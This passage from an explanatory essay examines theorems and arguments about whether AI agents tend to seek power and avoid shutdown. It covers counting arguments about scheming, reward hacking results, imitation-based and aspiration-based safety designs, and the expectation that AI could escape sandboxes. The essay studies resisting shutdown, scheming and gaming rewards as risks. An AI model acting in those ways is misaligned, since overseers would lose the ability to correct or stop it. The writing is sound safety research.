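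Alternatively, defenders could say that a sophisticated agent would see that the dreams are much the same and value them alike. Thorstad has some sympathy with this reply, but points out that it abandons the counting argument. If a thousand dreams are no more attractive than one shutdown state, we can infer little about what the agent will do from the number of states.

How much we can infer about one agent from a result about most goals depends on the agent's choice rule. Suppose Pac-Man values all four dreams equally, and we assign the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to the dreams, the cherry and the apple in each of the six possible orders. The table gives the chance that he chooses sleep, averaged over those orders.

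| Rule | One dream | Four dreams, valued separately | Four dreams, valued alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximiser | 33% | 67% | 33% |
| Satisficer, threshold 3 | 33% | 67% | 53% |
| Boltzmann, *T* = 10 | 33% | 67% | 64% |
| Uniform quantilizer, *q* = 1/2 | 33% | 67% | 67% |

The three extra dreams make no difference to the maximiser, because they are no better than the first, but they attract the other agents, which respond to duplicate options as the Boltzmann traveller did to a second bus. The exception is a quantilizer with *q* at 1/6 or below, which would behave like the maximiser. The premise that the listed outcomes really differ therefore matters more for the milder rules.

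### From keeping options open to controlling people

Thorstad also objects that the theorems support a different premise from the one at issue. They most directly support the claim that agents tend to avoid shutdown. This would help to explain why a machine intent on taking control would be hard to stop, but not why it would want control. Turner and colleagues conjectured, but did not prove, that optimal agents with a long horizon tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. Their measure of power applies to a machine that puts itself in the best position to save whales as well as to one that wants to rule.

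Keeping its options open might even give a machine a reason to leave people alone. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), J. Dmitri Gallow points out that other agents tend to make a machine face more decisions, so a future without humanity might offer it fewer choices.

Whether one agent's power reduces another's depends on how far they disagree. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, each of whom will go along with any topping another suggests. Each can bring about any outcome, so they all have absolute power over the pizza. If they wanted different toppings and refused to give way, one friend could get their choice only if the others couldn't prevent it. The premise is therefore most plausible where a machine and its operators want incompatible things and neither will defer, for example when they disagree about whether it should stay on.

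### Which positions count as more powerful

Tarsney's formal results show how much power can predict when we know almost nothing about an agent's goals. He assumes a maximiser with a "randomly generated" utility function, by which he means three things:

- Swapping utilities between outcomes never changes how likely a utility function is.
- Every region of the space of possible utility functions has some probability.
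- The probability that the agent values all outcomes equally is zero.

The agent chooses between two positions, each of which lets it bring about a range of lotteries. Tarsney considers four ways one range can be wider than another.

| How the wider range relates to the narrower one | What the random maximiser does |
|---|---|
| It contains the narrower range and more | Is more likely to choose the wider one |
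| It extends beyond the narrower range in every direction | Almost certainly chooses the wider one |
| It contains a relabelled copy of the narrower range | Is at least as likely to choose the wider one |
| It extends in every direction beyond a relabelled copy | Is more likely to choose the wider one |

The near-certain prediction holds only if there is a position that improves the agent's prospects whatever it wants. Tarsney admits that such a position is rarely available in real choices, because almost every action closes off something that another action would have left open.

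He also proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and predict which one random agents tend to choose. Suppose there are ten outcomes. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving each of the others with a probability of 1/9. In the second, it can raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/4, leaving each of the others at 1/12. An agent that values nine outcomes at 1 and one at 0 prefers the first position, where it expects 1 rather than 11/12. An agent that values one outcome at 1 and nine at 0 prefers the second, where it expects 1/4 rather than 1/9. Which position random agents tend to choose therefore depends on which kind of agent is more common.

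This gap matters less when an agent could gain absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome for certain. No maximiser can do better, whatever its goal. Near-absolute power is almost as attractive, because small changes in the available lotteries cause only small changes in expected utility. Tarsney therefore thinks the prediction is stronger for a superhuman machine with a good chance of dominating the world than for a machine with many rivals, for which seeking power is risky and rules out other things it might want.

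### Tarsney's results without maximising

In all of Tarsney's proofs, the value of a position is the value of the best lottery available there, because a maximiser will go on to choose that lottery. Extending the proofs to other decision rules requires specifying how an agent values a position when it may not choose the best lottery later.

Suppose the agent still judges each position by the best lottery it offers. A Boltzmann chooser is then more likely than not to choose a position that extends another in every direction, but is never certain to. A random satisficer would accept absolute power if at least one outcome were good enough, but it would be equally likely to choose a modest position that also reached its threshold. A quantilizer with equal base probabilities for the two positions behaves like a maximiser when *q* is 1/2 or less, and is equally likely to choose either position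 when *q* is 1.

If the agent instead averages over its own later choices, as the noisy planners of Baker and colleagues did, it may avoid a wider range of options. Suppose Pac-Man can enter a room with a cherry and an apple, or a room that also has a wheel giving the cherry, the apple or death with equal probability. The second room has a wider range of lotteries. The utilities 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to the three outcomes in six ways, each a different goal, and the wheel is always worth 5. When the fruits are worth 10 and 5 or 10 and 0, the wheel lowers the value of the second room because a Boltzmann chooser might spin it by mistake. The wheel helps only when the fruits are worth 5 and 0. Four of the six goals therefore favour the room with fewer options at any temperature above 0, so even Tarsney's weakest kind of convergence fails.

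### The price of power

Something can be useful without being worth pursuing. Gallow observes that being a billionaire would help most people achieve most of their aims, yet few try to become one, because the attempt would take too much time and probably fail. Thorstad adds that there can also be moral reasons against pursuing something useful. Money would serve many of a philosopher's goals, but a philosopher who also cares about fairness and other people's welfare won't rob a bank, even if sure of getting away with it.

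Bostrom moves from the claim that power would help with most goals to the claim that most agents are likely to pursue it. Thorstad argues that even the second claim is not enough for a catastrophe, because agents would have to pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means for an action to "promote" a goal, and that the standard accounts don't support the argument's alarming conclusion.

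The human examples depend on people having several values that restrain one another. A machine with a single narrow goal would lack that restraint, though it would still have to weigh the risk of failure. If a position would improve an agent's prospects whatever its goal, Tarsney's results imply that almost any maximiser would accept some risk to reach it. How much depends on what it already has. A maximiser that can either settle for a position worth 0.6 or gamble on one worth 0.9, with failure worth 0, will gamble if the chance of success is above two-thirds.

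A random satisficer with a threshold of 0.5 always finds the safe position acceptable, and it finds the gamble acceptable too once the chance of success reaches about 56%. It gambles half the time at both 60% and 95%, whereas a maximiser plays safe at 60% and always gambles at 95%. The satisficer is therefore less likely than a maximiser to bid for power when the odds justify it, but more likely to do so when they don't.

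### Agents with random desires

Gallow supposes that a superintelligent maximiser called Sia has random goals, without asking whether a real agent's goals would be random, and works out what she would do. The value Sia assigns to each possible world is drawn from a distribution that is symmetric around the same average for every world, and it gives no information about the values she assigns to the others. She can also have desires about her own actions, so she might dislike seizing resources regardless of what she gained.

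If Sia has only two options in a one-off decision, she is equally likely to prefer either. Gallow finds three biases when Sia has more options or makes several decisions in a row.

Sia is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. An act whose result is certain can be worth anything from very little to a great deal, while the value of an act with many possible results is an average of their values and so tends to fall in the middle. The more certain act is therefore more often the best option, and also more often the worst. In Gallow's illustration with three acts, the chances of being chosen are 38%, 33% and 29%. With *n* acts, each has at least a 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of being chosen, which is 25% for three acts.

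She also tends to preserve her desires. Suppose she can keep them and then choose between *a* and *b*, or change them so that she will choose *a*. Keeping them gives her two results to pick from, while changing them gives her one. If all three results have the same distribution of values, she keeps her desires two-thirds of the time.

Sia's third bias is towards having more choices later, and it can be very large. In one example, she is offered a different prize each day and must either take it, which ends the game, or wait for the next. With ten prizes, each equally likely to be the one she wants most, there is a 90% chance that she waits on the first day for one of the other nine.

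This resembles the Pac-Man result, but Gallow shows that it doesn't amount to a desire to survive. Suppose Sia can take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, and gets the same choice again each time she survives. Only roulette can lead to further choices, so the bias towards more choices leads her to pull the trigger. The bias against leaving things to chance may work against this. When a reader asked about a case where the two biases conflicted, Gallow replied in *Instrumental Convergence?* that he had no idea which would be stronger.

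A bias can make an act more likely than any alternative and still leave it unlikely. Gallow notes that people asked to pick a number between one and a billion choose 500,000,000 more often than 456,034, but rarely choose either. So a small bias does not show that a superintelligent agent will probably exterminate humanity. This objection is weaker when many plans share the same first step. If an agent is equally likely to follow any of 100 plans, and 90 of them begin by acquiring computing power, there is a 90% chance that it will start that way, even though each plan has only a 1% chance of being chosen.

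Some of Gallow's assumptions can be disputed. Readers objected that agents usually value similar worlds similarly, so learning how much an agent values one world would tell us something about how much it values similar ones. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals, which challenges the standard reason for expecting Sia to keep hers.

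The bias against chance can also reverse if Sia doesn't maximise. Uncertain acts tend to have middling expected utilities. If Sia were a random satisficer with a threshold above the average value of a world, uncertain acts would therefore meet it less often than acts with certain results, and she would still be biased against them. With a threshold below the average, uncertain acts would meet it more often, and the bias would reverse.

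### From rearranged goals to the actual goal

Thorstad's newest challenge concerns the premise that an agent could as easily have had one rearrangement of its values across states as another. Take an agent that assigns a value of 3 to shutdown and no more than 2 to any of seven other states. Only one rearrangement in eight leaves the 3 on shutdown, so most favour staying on. But the agent acts on the values it has, which favour shutdown. Its behaviour under rearranged values matters only if it could easily have ended up with them.

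Thorstad compares this with someone who can help an old woman across the street or rob her, and who values these outcomes at 1 and −100. Swapping the values would make this person a robber. If we add blackmail at −150 and murder at −500, 18 of the 24 ways to assign the four values rank a crime highest. But considering more crimes doesn't make the person any more likely to have grown up a criminal.

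Suppose *n* times as many goals favour staying on as favour shutdown, but training makes each goal that favours shutdown *k* times as likely as each goal that favours staying on. The odds that the agent has a goal that favours staying on are then *n* to *k*. If *k* is fixed, enough ways to stay on will make such a goal more likely than not. But *k* isn't fixed in the street example. If a decent upbringing makes a person 99% likely to rank helping first, *k* is 99 when robbery is the only crime and 297 when there are three crimes, because the extra crimes divide the remaining 1% without changing the 99%.

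Training might work like this for shutdown if it directly taught the agent to accept being switched off. It is less clear that training would work this way in the unfamiliar situations Krakovna and Kramar modelled, where it had not determined how much the agent valued shutdown or the alternatives.

### The dispute over counting arguments

The same disagreement appears in a wider debate about counting arguments. *Counting arguments in AI safety* gives their general form: a space contains many more Xs than Ys, so without a strong reason to expect a Y, we should expect an X. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, attacked a version about "schemers", AI systems that behave well in training so that they can gain power later. Joe Carlsmith, an AI safety researcher, had suggested that training might well produce schemers because a great many goals would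 lead a system to scheme, while good behaviour for its own sake requires fairly specific goals.

Belrose and Pope replied with the addition example that Turner cites. By the same reasoning, a network should almost never learn to add, because nearly all the functions that fit its training examples fail on new ones. That network had 992 training examples, and the number of functions that fit them has more than 430 million digits.

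Networks do learn to add, even though they can also represent the bad functions. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained some networks to fail on new examples, and these still got nearly perfect scores on their training data. In one illustration, ordinary training reached 98.5% accuracy on new examples, while many nearby solutions scored below 53%, where guessing would score 50%.

Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that one should treat possibilities as equally likely when there is no reason to favour any of them. Its results depend on how one divides up the possibilities. If the only two are that an event happens and that it doesn't, the rule gives any event a 50% chance. Dreamland relies on the same weakness by dividing one harmless ending into many.

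They also doubt that an AI system has a separate "slot" for its goal, which training could fill with any goal while leaving the rest of the system unchanged. In their view, training shapes behaviour as a whole, and people then describe some of that behaviour as pursuing a goal. If they are right, the goals that could fill such a slot are the wrong thing to count. The theorem doesn't require a slot, because Turner and Tadepalli also treat training itself as the procedure that is redirected by changing the rewards, but applying it this way requires evidence that swapping rewards does redirect training.

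Carlsmith agreed that his reasoning would once have given real weight to the prediction that networks memorise instead of generalising, but he wasn't sure this would have been unreasonable before anyone had tested it. He argued that learning that networks generalise doesn't by itself show that scheming is improbable, as long as we don't know which goals training favours. Other defenders wanted to count a network's possible settings instead of its possible functions, but critics answered that nobody understands those settings well enough.

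In the addition example, training evidently favours the right function by an enormous factor. The factor *k* for accepting shutdown may be far smaller, because developers can check millions of sums against the right answers but have far fewer chances to test how a system behaves when it could gain control by misbehaving.

Turner, who proved the main theorems, now sides with the critics. In 2024 Turner wrote that the mistaken idea that reinforcement learning produces reward maximisers had misdirected thousands of hours of work on the theorems. The proofs remain valid, so this criticism concerns how the theorems are used. Turner thought the 2022 paper was more likely than the 2021 one to apply to realistic training, and has suggested that the theorems are relevant to agents that plan with an internal utility function. Turner still worries that people will deliberately turn AI systems into agents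 and set them to work on very large projects.

### What designers can't rule out

The best case for the theorems doesn't assume that all goals are equally likely. Designers choose the training, but they can't yet predict or reliably inspect the goals it produces. If keeping options open serves most goals, then designers who want a machine to accept shutdown need a positive reason to think that training has given it a goal that is an exception. Tarsney describes a similar step in the argument for catastrophic risk. According to that argument, if agents tend to seek power by default, it is hard to be very confident, before putting a new one to work, that training has removed the tendency. He doesn't defend this step, and he thinks it is unclear whether such tendencies will be hard to remove reliably. But he says that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power would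 be more than enough to worry about.

Suppose a thousand times as many goals favour staying on as favour shutdown, and training makes each goal that favours shutdown *k* = 10,000 times as likely as each of the others. The agent still has about a 9% chance of wanting to stay on. A designer who can't tell whether *k* is 10,000 or ten million should take that possibility seriously, although the calculation doesn't address whether the agent would harm anyone to stay on.

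Thorstad replies that a superintelligent agent would need only imperfect moral learning to see that shutting down is better than disempowering humanity. To show that language models already have this kind of moral understanding, Thorstad told OpenAI's GPT-4o that its only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. Its answer is good evidence that it understood the question, but weak evidence about what would motivate an agent with real opportunities. Thorstad's 2024 paper itself distinguished moral understanding from moral motivation.

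If training favours some goals, the average chance of survival depends on the decision rule. For example, training might make Pac-Man rank the ghost first among the outcomes 90% of the time, and second or third 5% of the time each. With utilities of 10, 5 and 0, a maximiser then goes to the ghost 90% of the time. A satisficer with a threshold of 3 does so only 47.5% of the time, because when the ghost is worth 10 it is equally willing to take the fruit worth 5. If training instead makes Pac-Man rank the ghost last 90% of the time, and first or second 5% of the time each, the maximiser and the satisficer both go to it 5% of the time. A Boltzmann chooser with a temperature of 10 does so about 21% of the time.

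## Choice rules that are biased away from power

Turner has listed several ways to prevent the theorem about most goals from applying. Designers could learn enough about an agent's goal in advance to rule out most of the rearrangements that favour power. They could use a choice rule that favours some options for reasons other than their utility. They could hope that the environment lacks the necessary symmetries, although the tendency to seek power probably persists despite small irregularities. Or they could only study what a trained network has learned, and let nobody run it as an agent.

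Turner illustrates how well designers would need to know the goal with an agent that sees a green pixel whenever it has sought power. If its designers know that its utility function gives 0 to any history containing a green pixel, they have good reason to expect it not to seek power. Turner considers relying on such knowledge risky in practice, because people often don't know what an objective will lead to when they specify it.

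### Telling the ghost from the fruit

A rule that uses only utility treats a ghost worth 10 exactly like a cherry worth 10. To favour the ghost over that cherry, a rule must use some other fact about the ghost, such as that it ends the game or that people often choose it.

Suppose a designer wants Pac-Man to accept the ghost more readily, as a stand-in for shutdown. The designer adds a fixed bonus to whatever the ghost is worth, and Pac-Man maximises the total. With utilities of 10, 5 and 0, the effect depends on the size of the bonus:

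- Below 5, he picks the ghost under two of the six goals, as before.
- Between 5 and 10, he picks it under four.
- Above 10, he picks it under all six.

This agent's rule is biased relative to the original utilities, but the agent is also an ordinary maximiser of the totals. Because those totals always include a bonus for the ghost, most rearrangements of the agent's goal are not goals it could have had. Biasing the rule and knowing something about the goal can therefore be two descriptions of the same measure.

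The bonus has to match what is at stake. If the utilities are 1,000, 500 and 0, a bonus of 11 changes nothing. If the coffee robot gets a bonus of more than 8 for staying put, it never fetches coffee.

The designer also needs a test for which options deserve the bonus. This is easy for a ghost in a maze but hard for a plan with thousands of steps, any of which might give a machine control over something. Imitating humans avoids the need for such a test, because examples of human behaviour already favour some options over others.

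### Imitation and reference policies

The counting argument does not apply to a pure imitator, because the argument rearranges an agent's utility function and a pure imitator has none. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, call an objective consequentialist if it scores outcomes and deontological if it scores actions directly, as imitation does. Consequentialist objectives are attractive because a designer can reward an agent for curing cancer without knowing how to do it. An imitator cannot be expected to find a cure if none of its demonstrators knows one.

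Designers therefore often start with human-like behaviour as a reference and add some optimisation. A quantilizer does this within its 1/*q* limit, while a divergence penalty does it by penalising larger departures from the reference more heavily. Both depend on the reference. *Embedded Agency* points out that a quantilizer has no special reason to keep its own rule when it improves itself or builds another agent. A good reference might therefore protect people from one machine but not from its successors, unless building an unrestrained successor is very unlikely under the reference.

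For a language model, the reference is usually a network trained to predict text, much of it from the internet. Such a reference can be biased towards power as well as away from it. One danger, discussed in Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), is that the text includes a lot of speculation that powerful AI will be hard to align, and a model that learns this might come to act accordingly. Hu and colleagues found some evidence for such an effect in 2025, when training a model on documents about reward hacking made it hack rewards. Developers could filter out this material, but the resulting model might be less useful for alignment research.

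### When the reference is only a prediction

Even if the humans are trustworthy, designers have only a model's predictions of how likely the humans are to take each action. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) showed in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that an agent that stays close to such a model may not stay close to the humans.

Suppose a human assistant never cuts the power to a building, but a model of the assistant gives this a probability of one in a thousand. The model is good, since the assistant's divergence from it is only about 0.001. An agent that copies the model exactly has a divergence of 0 from the model but an infinite divergence from the assistant, because it sometimes cuts the power and the assistant never does.

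The problem is worse in new situations. Cohen and colleagues analyse an ideal imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about how the humans behave. It gives more weight to hypotheses with shorter programs, halving the weight for each extra bit, and updates the weights as it sees more behaviour. The argument then has three steps:

1. Take any hypothesis that fits the humans' behaviour so far. Another hypothesis agrees with it until some unprecedented event occurs, and from then on predicts behaviour that earns nearly as much reward as possible.
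2. Since the event has never occurred, past behaviour cannot distinguish the two hypotheses. If the second needs *Δ* extra bits, it keeps at least 2⁻ᐞ times the weight of the first, where the exponent is minus *Δ*.
3. After the event, an agent can follow the high-reward policy with a total divergence from the imitator of at most about *Δ* bits, however long it continues.

The extra program has to describe the event and the reward, so *Δ* is small when both are simple. If *Δ* were 20 bits, the imitator would give the switch a probability of at least about one in a million. A divergence limit of 20 bits would then allow the agent to make the switch with certainty, even if no human would behave that way.

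Collecting more data hardly helps. It only makes the simplest unprecedented event more complicated to describe, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

The theorem concerns an imitator that no computer could run exactly and an agent able to find the high-reward policy. It doesn't prove that this policy involves seeking power. Cohen and colleagues argue separately that an advanced agent in the real world might have to take control of its reward and stop people from interfering to secure maximal reward permanently.

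### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on a language model, Mixtral-8x7B. They trained it to play a teacher talking to a student, and rewarded it when a second model rated the student's replies as positive. They limited the teacher's total divergence from the original Mixtral over each conversation to 10 or 20 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits).

With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then tended to say nothing either, and an empty reply counted as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. Starting this pattern used much of the budget, but continuing it used very little. With 10 nats, the teacher was silent less consistently.

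With a budget of 10 nats, an agent can always behave in a way that has a probability of only 1 in 22,000 under the model of human behaviour. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher would repeatedly ignore remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" in even 1 in 22,000 real conversations. If they are right, the agent was further from real human behaviour than from the model of it. When GPT-3.5 Turbo compared transcripts, it also rated the original model better than the 20-nat teacher 89% of the time.

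With a total divergence budget of 10 nats, the teacher gave empty replies about as often in long conversations as in short ones. With 20 nats, it gave them more often in long conversations. A developer who looked only at the average divergence per word would have expected fewer empty replies in long conversations.

The evidence is limited to seven training runs, one of which Cohen and colleagues discarded because the agent earned much less reward than the others. A silent teacher is also much less dangerous than a machine that resists shutdown. But the mechanism would work the same way for more dangerous behaviour, as long as it was simple enough for the reference model not to rule it out.

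### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator as a remedy. It keeps the most plausible hypotheses about what the humans would do and gives each action the lowest probability it has under any of those hypotheses.

| | Wait | Knock | Force the door | Ask for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis A | 90% | 10% | 0 | – |
| Hypothesis B | 60% | 0 | 40% | – |
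| Ordinary imitator | 75% | 5% | 20% | – |
| Pessimistic imitator | 60% | 0 | 0 | 40% |

The ordinary imitator averages the hypotheses, so it gives forcing the door a 20% probability, which an optimiser can amplify. The pessimistic imitator gives forcing the door zero probability and uses the remaining probability to ask for help. If its hypotheses include the true description of the humans, it never gives an action a higher probability than the humans do. Any limit on divergence from this imitator is then at least as strict as the same limit on divergence from the humans.

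The probability of asking for help tends to 0 as the imitator learns. But the exact method requires too much computation to run, and Cohen and colleagues had no practical approximation to test. A small collection of models might replace the set of hypotheses, though it could leave out the one that mattered. The method would also rule out useful strategies that no human would think of.

### Passing a target from step to step

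The SatisfIA project, which began in 2023, gives the agent a target instead of something to maximise. Heitzig (2024) began a series of posts about its results with *Aspiration-based, non-maximizing AI agent designs*. In the simplest version, described in *Formal framework, basic algorithm* (Heitzig, Dima and Fischer), the agent tries to make the expected value of one quantity equal to a given number.

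Suppose an agent aims to buy an average of 6 apples. It goes to a market that is equally likely to have 12 apples or 4. Before it arrives, it can achieve any average from 0 to 8, so its target is three-quarters of the way up the range. When it sees what the market has, it aims three-quarters of the way up the new range, so it buys either 9 apples or 3, which average 6.

Adjusting the target in this way would have helped Sally, the satisficer who wanted to rewrite herself before a game show. Her possible averages before the coin toss run from 8.5 to 9 paperclips, so her target of 9 is at the top of the range. If she won the toss, she would therefore aim for the top of the new range and wait for the 10. She would not need to rewrite herself, although with such a high target she would already behave like a maximiser.

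The agent can pick one action freely and then find another to compensate. Suppose it needs 6 apples on average, a nearby stall sells bags of 4 and a wholesaler sells crates of 12. The agent can go to the stall three-quarters of the time and to the wholesaler otherwise. Heitzig later widened the target to an interval, which leaves more freedom. If any average from 5 to 7 is acceptable, the agent can go to the stall seven-eighths of the time.

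Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, extend the method to several quantities at once. A target might be to buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mixture of apples and oranges, for at most €1 each. They prove that the agent can meet any achievable target on average if it has a complete model of a finite environment in which no state recurs.

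The set of achievable averages can have a complicated shape, so the agent works with a simpler set inside it. For two quantities, this is a triangle whose corners are the averages achieved by three reference policies. For a single quantity, it is the range between the averages achieved by the minimising and maximising policies. The agent therefore has to work out the maximising policy, even if it never follows it.

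An agent can meet a guarantee about averages by mixing extreme plans with modest ones, as a satisficer with an upper limit might. Dima and colleagues suggest favouring actions that keep the variation in results small. Designers can also include the probabilities of particular events in the target, such as at least a 90% chance that the coffee arrives and at most a 1% chance that the robot enters a locked room. This would limit power-seeking directly, but only where it involves events that the designers had thought of and could define.

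### Extra criteria for choosing among acceptable actions

A target usually leaves many acceptable actions, and Dima and colleagues propose further criteria for choosing among them. One is the disordering potential of a state, which measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future from there. It is the highest entropy that any policy could give to the sequence of later states.

If the result of every action is certain and the agent can choose any of *n* final outcomes in one step, the disordering potential is ln *n*. For Pac-Man, it is 0 after going left to the ghost and ln 2, or about 0.69, after going right. Whenever results are certain, the disordering potential has the same formula as the soft value of a robot with no goal and a temperature of 1. That robot stayed on because options raised the value of its position, whereas here options count against an action.

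Another criterion is divergence from a default policy, which might be learned by watching people do similar tasks. This criterion has the same weakness that Cohen and colleagues found in learned references. Dima and colleagues advise using Boltzmann choice instead of minimising any of these measures outright, because strongly optimising a safety measure could also have unintended results.

An example shows how much these criteria matter. Pac-Man has a target of exactly 5 and can mix outcomes as he likes. Each row of the table covers two of the six goals.

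| Ghost's utility | Lowest possible chance of the ghost | Highest possible chance of the ghost |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1/2 |

When the ghost is worth 5, for example, he can meet the target by always picking it or by tossing a coin between the fruits worth 10 and 0. If he avoids the ghost whenever the target allows, he survives under all six goals. If he minimises disordering potential, he picks the ghost two-thirds of the time on average. If he meets the target using utilities alone, he picks it the usual one-third of the time on average. In this example, any safety comes entirely from the criterion, because the target is compatible with almost any attitude to survival.

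SatisfIA's members think safety may require a target, but they don't claim that a target is enough. They prefer to choose among acceptable plans by explicit safety criteria rather than at random.

The criteria could also encourage needless destruction. Breaking a vase reduces what a robot can do later, so it slightly lowers the robot's disordering potential. A robot with a strong preference for low potential might therefore break the vase, unless another criterion counted against it.

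### Are limits on optimisation worth their cost?

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* treats satisficers and quantilizers as possible protection against errors in the reward. But DeepMind expects them to reduce performance too much to be worthwhile, because they restrict all of an agent's planning. This is a judgement rather than a measurement, since by April 2025 researchers had not tested most optimisation-limiting designs in frontier systems. The objection is also weaker for a rule that restricts only certain kinds of plan.

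Myopic training with approval feedback was the main exception to the lack of testing. For example, a coding agent that first writes tests and then writes a program to pass them can earn more reward under ordinary training by writing easy tests. Under myopic training, an overseer scores the tests on whether they look useful, and the program's later success does not affect that score. Farquhar and colleagues reported in 2025 that this prevented such multi-step reward hacking in language-model agents.

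Approval depends on the step itself as well as its outcome, so it can provide the kind of bias that the theorem allows. An overseer could refuse an unnecessary request for computing power even if it would help with the task. The protection depends on the overseer's judgement, and DeepMind accepts that a very powerful agent could still exploit it.

Marklund and colleagues argue formally for intermediate levels of capability. They judge an agent against two baselines. The higher is the value achieved by an agent that knows nothing about its environment, such as a robot with an untrained network that falls over and lies there. The lower is the value achieved by a highly capable agent that maximises a goal unrelated to its designer's. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between the two.

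Their first theorem concerns a capable maximiser. To keep it above the threshold, a designer must convey at least this much information about the true goal:

*D*/*p*

Here *p* is the highest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. *D* is a divergence that grows as the lower baseline approaches 0. If the threshold is 0.5 and the lower baseline, with an allowance for its spread, is 0.01, then *D* is about 2.3 bits. If *p* is one in a billion, the designer needs at least 2.3 billion bits, or about 290 megabytes.

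Developers can easily collect that much data. Marklund and colleagues believe that the real requirement is far higher, because just describing one safe outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes. Their theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the others. They extend it to groups of outcomes with equal values, but still assume that the groups are independent. We can learn little from the bound about a system that can generalise well from a few human judgements to very different situations.

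They then consider an agent that stays near a harmless reference. It uses base-weighted Boltzmann choice, and its base is the best policies available to a completely ignorant agent. If some of these reference policies are really better than others, then however little information the designer can convey, the agent does better than the reference for some imperfect goal and some level of optimisation. They call this "Goldilocks' Law". Together with the first theorem, it implies that suitably limited capability can give better results than either no capability or too much.

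The law gives neither the size of the improvement nor a way to find the right level. *Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that nobody can locate in advance the point at which optimisation becomes harmful, because this depends on errors in the goal that designers cannot describe. It recommends leaving a safety margin by stopping training early or restricting the model's size, though neither measure specifically biases the model against power.

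### Small errors in the goal

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, ask how accurate a goal must be for strong optimisation to be safe. In one example, an AI controls a railway junction as two trains approach. Its goal agrees with human values on three of the four possible outcomes.

| Outcome | Human value | AI's value |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
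| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0 | 1 |

A maximiser causes the crash every time. Cross and colleagues also study a world that varies continuously, in which training limits how often the agent's values can differ noticeably from human ones. They prove that, however strict the limit, some goal meets it and still leads a strong enough optimiser to the worst outcome. This goal can match human values almost everywhere but have a very narrow spike in value at the worst outcome.

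This proves that such goals exist, but not that training is likely to produce one. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this and call the goal in their proof unnatural. Estimating the risk would require knowing which goals training tends to produce, and the lack of this knowledge also limits the theorems about power.

They suggest quantilizers as one way forward. In the railway example, the benefit depends on the base. With *q* = 1/2 and a uniform base, a quantilizer picks either the crash or the outcome in which both trains go straight. It crashes the trains half the time, twice as often as an agent that chooses completely at random. Suppose the base instead describes human signallers who cause a crash once in 1,000 times and usually let both trains go straight. The quantilizer then causes a crash once in 500 times and otherwise lets both trains go straight.

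### Tasks that need power

Some useful tasks require power. An agent would make little progress on developing a new drug, for example, without laboratories, money or computing time. Turner doubts that people will want to entirely remove the tendency to seek power, because they will probably want capable agents to gain some power on their behalf.

An aspiration-based agent faces the conflict when its target is ambitious. It must meet the target, and it uses its safety criteria only to choose among the ways of doing so. If Pac-Man's target is 10 instead of 5, he must take whichever outcome is worth 10. He then survives under four of the six goals, as a maximiser does, and a preference for low disordering potential makes no difference.

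Designers could instead give the safety criterion priority and let the agent miss its target. That would be acceptable for a task like getting coffee, but designers would be more tempted to relax the criterion for more valuable tasks. They could also have the agent ask a person whenever its task seemed to need more power. This keeps the decision with people, but it causes delays and relies on them to judge each request well.

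People could also give an AI agent the power it needs in advance. DeepMind recommends giving an agent no more access than its task requires. A coding agent, for example, might be able to read the whole internet but write only to a short list of sites. It would then have less need to acquire more access, and its operators could treat any attempt to do so as a warning sign. Such limits change the agent's options rather than how it chooses among them, so they work only as long as the agent can't get around them. DeepMind expects that AI systems will eventually be able to escape traditional sandboxes, because the software that enforces them always has flaws.
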